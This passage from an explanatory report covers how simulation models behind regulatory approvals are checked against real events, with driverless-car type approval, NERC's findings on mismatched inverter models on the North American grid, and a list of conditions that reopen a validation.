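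The authority that judges the reports varies by country. Under the 1958 agreement, one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and others accept the approval. At a drafting meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the accepting authorities would also need the expertise that the regulation requires. The British representative answered that only the granting authority would. A country where a driverless car crashes may therefore depend on another country's specialists to judge how the crash affects the approval.

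Somebody also has to rerun a reported crash in the simulator to find out whether the simulator was wrong. In the earlier braking example, the authority accepted 640 simulated stops on dry roads, each with more than 2.1 metres to spare. Suppose a year later one of the cars brakes for a stalled van at 55 km/h on a dry road and needs 23.0 metres to stop. The simulator calculates 19.8 metres for the same case, which is 3.2 metres too short.

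Every simulated stop with between 2.1 and 3.2 metres to spare is now in doubt. If there are 50 of these, only 590 passes are left, and the manufacturer has to repeat the 50 on a track or count them as failures. It also has to find the cause, which might be worn tyres that the simulation left out. It can do all this only if it kept the old simulator version and the results of each run, as the UN's rules on driver assistance already recommend.

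### Inverter models and the power grid

The longest record of developers' models failing to match real events comes from the North American power grid. Grid planners calculate in advance whether the network will survive the loss of a line or a power station, and for this they need a model of every large plant. Traditional power stations are fairly easy to model because their heavy spinning generators react to a disturbance in well-understood ways. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software controls how they respond to changes in voltage or frequency. Manufacturers write that software and supply models of it.

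A short circuit on a power line makes the voltage dip over a wide area until switches isolate the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. Plants are meant to "ride through" the dip and keep running. In August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on transmission lines, and solar plants cut their output by about 1,200 megawatts, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. Many of the plants' inverters had misread the grid's frequency while the short circuits distorted the voltage, and others were set to stop supplying power whenever the voltage was low.

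A 2021 fault near Odessa, Texas, itself involved only 192 megawatts but led solar plants up to 200 miles away to drop 1,100 megawatts, according to pv magazine USA's *NERC Category 2 wake-up call* (2026). A routine fault in the same region in 2022 took 2,555 megawatts offline, and the frequency of the Texas grid fell from its normal 60 hertz to 59.7, according to pv magazine's *Inverter-based resource performance history leads to US regulatory change* (2026). The 2,555 megawatts included some output from conventional power stations. Investigators of such events also found that some inverters shut down because the voltage wave had suddenly shifted in time, or to protect their own internal circuits.

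The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, investigates these events and writes reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can make binding. NERC (2025) counted ten large disturbances since 2016 with a combined loss of nearly 15,000 megawatts, about 10,000 of that between 2020 and 2024. Planning studies had predicted none of them, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards, although recalculating a known event is normally the easiest test of a model.

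### Why the models were wrong

One reason is that no single organisation was responsible for the whole chain. In the past, plant designers and grid analysts could work separately because spinning generators were predictable. *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, from MRO, one of NERC's regional partners, explains that inverter manufacturers lacked adequate specifications for how their equipment should behave on the grid, and that the models did not reflect its real behaviour.

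In June 2024 NERC ordered plant owners to submit their settings and models. So few replied that it had to extend the deadline. Henry and Penney (2025), in *NERC Modelling Alert and NERC Update to IBRWG*, report final responses from 1,601 generating facilities. Many owners did not have the data, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form.

For 150 plants, NERC compared the settings that the owner reported for the equipment on site with those in the owner's model file and in the model of the whole regional grid. The figures show how often they matched:

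| Setting | Owner's model file | Grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 87% |
| How strongly it cuts output when the frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| How strongly it raises output when the frequency is low | 41% | 46% |
| How far the frequency must fall before it responds | 42% | 35% |

The strength of the response matters as much as whether it is switched on, and checking only the latter would have found no fault in the models. A 100-megawatt plant with a typical setting of 5 percent cuts its output by about 10 megawatts if the frequency rises by 0.3 hertz. If the model uses 10 percent instead, the calculated cut is only 5 megawatts, and a planner adding up hundreds of such plants underestimates the region's response.

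Owners typed the on-site settings into a worksheet, so some mismatches may come from typing errors or different units, and the model may sometimes have been right. That would be only mildly reassuring, because it would mean the owners had misreported their own settings.

NERC also found that 66 percent of protection settings did not let the inverters use their full ability to ride through a disturbance. Those plants disconnect sooner than their equipment requires, which a model with the manufacturer's default settings would not show. RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7 percent of owners submitted both a standard model and a manufacturer-specific one, so planners could seldom compare the two. Five manufacturers made 83 percent of the equipment by capacity, so an error in one company's model can be repeated in plants across the continent.

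### The 2025 alert

On 20 May 2025 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*. It urges grid companies to ask for evidence that each model matches measurements of the actual product, and to review the plants already running. It asks plant owners to check that what they installed is what the planners studied, and to verify any change against the model before making it in the field. Owners should also track every firmware update, because an update can unintentionally reset a plant's settings to the factory defaults.

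Companies had to answer NERC's questions by 18 August 2025, but they face no penalty for ignoring the recommended actions. Two of the questions get to the heart of the matter: whether an owner can compare a plant's behaviour after a disturbance with its model, and whether it tells the grid companies about changes that affect performance. Henry (2025), in *Update on NERC IBR-Related Activities*, presented the answers to both as charts to a Texas working group that September. In February 2026 the Texas reliability body was still planning to follow up the responses with planners and plant owners, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026). (ERCOT runs the Texas grid.)

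Early signs from the grid are mixed. ERCOT reported that ride-through failures in Texas stayed below 500 megawatts in 2025, far less than in either Odessa event. That could reflect better settings, or just a year without a badly placed fault. Some old problems persisted, including faulty frequency measurements that stopped plant controllers from working properly. Farther west, CAISO, NERC and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) confirmed in October that widespread cuts in inverter output were continuing.

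Binding rules are following slowly. According to the Federal Register (2026), FERC had directed NERC to write standards for modelling inverters and for validating and verifying the models. In a ballot that closed in September 2025, the industry approved all the proposed modelling standards except the one on verifying the models of individual plants. NERC sent them all to FERC that November, including that one, and ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) listed them as still under review in February. Plants with a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) that connect at 60 kilovolts or more had to register with NERC by 15 May 2026, which brought many smaller solar farms under its rules for the first time.

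The standard that may help reviewers most requires plants to record at least 64 measurements per cycle of the alternating current (3,840 a second), with synchronised clocks, and to hand over the data within 90 days of an event. An engineer can then feed the measured voltage and frequency into a plant's model and compare the calculated and recorded output. If the model predicts recovery in one second and the real plant took five minutes, the engineer knows which plant to visit and which other plants use the same inverter.

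The same gap exists for data centres, which can suddenly disconnect during a disturbance. NERC issued another alert at its highest level about them in May 2026. Grid models could not predict the behaviour of 77 percent of the data-centre load that NERC had evaluated, about 25,500 of 33,300 megawatts, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*.

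### Events that should reopen a validation

A reviewer can write these into the conditions of an approval, with a number wherever one is possible:

- A new version of the tool moves the figure of merit in a standard set of cases by more than an agreed amount.
- Small changes since the last full validation add up to more than that amount, ignoring signs.
- The product changes in a way that affects the tool's inputs, including through a software update or a reset to factory settings.
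- Someone wants to use the tool outside its validated range, or a new team takes over running it.
- A real event differs from the calculation by more than the stated uncertainty, or the tool cannot reproduce the event afterwards.
- Another user finds an error in the same code, in a related code, or in an experiment that the validation relied on.
- A fixed date passes, even if none of the above has happened.
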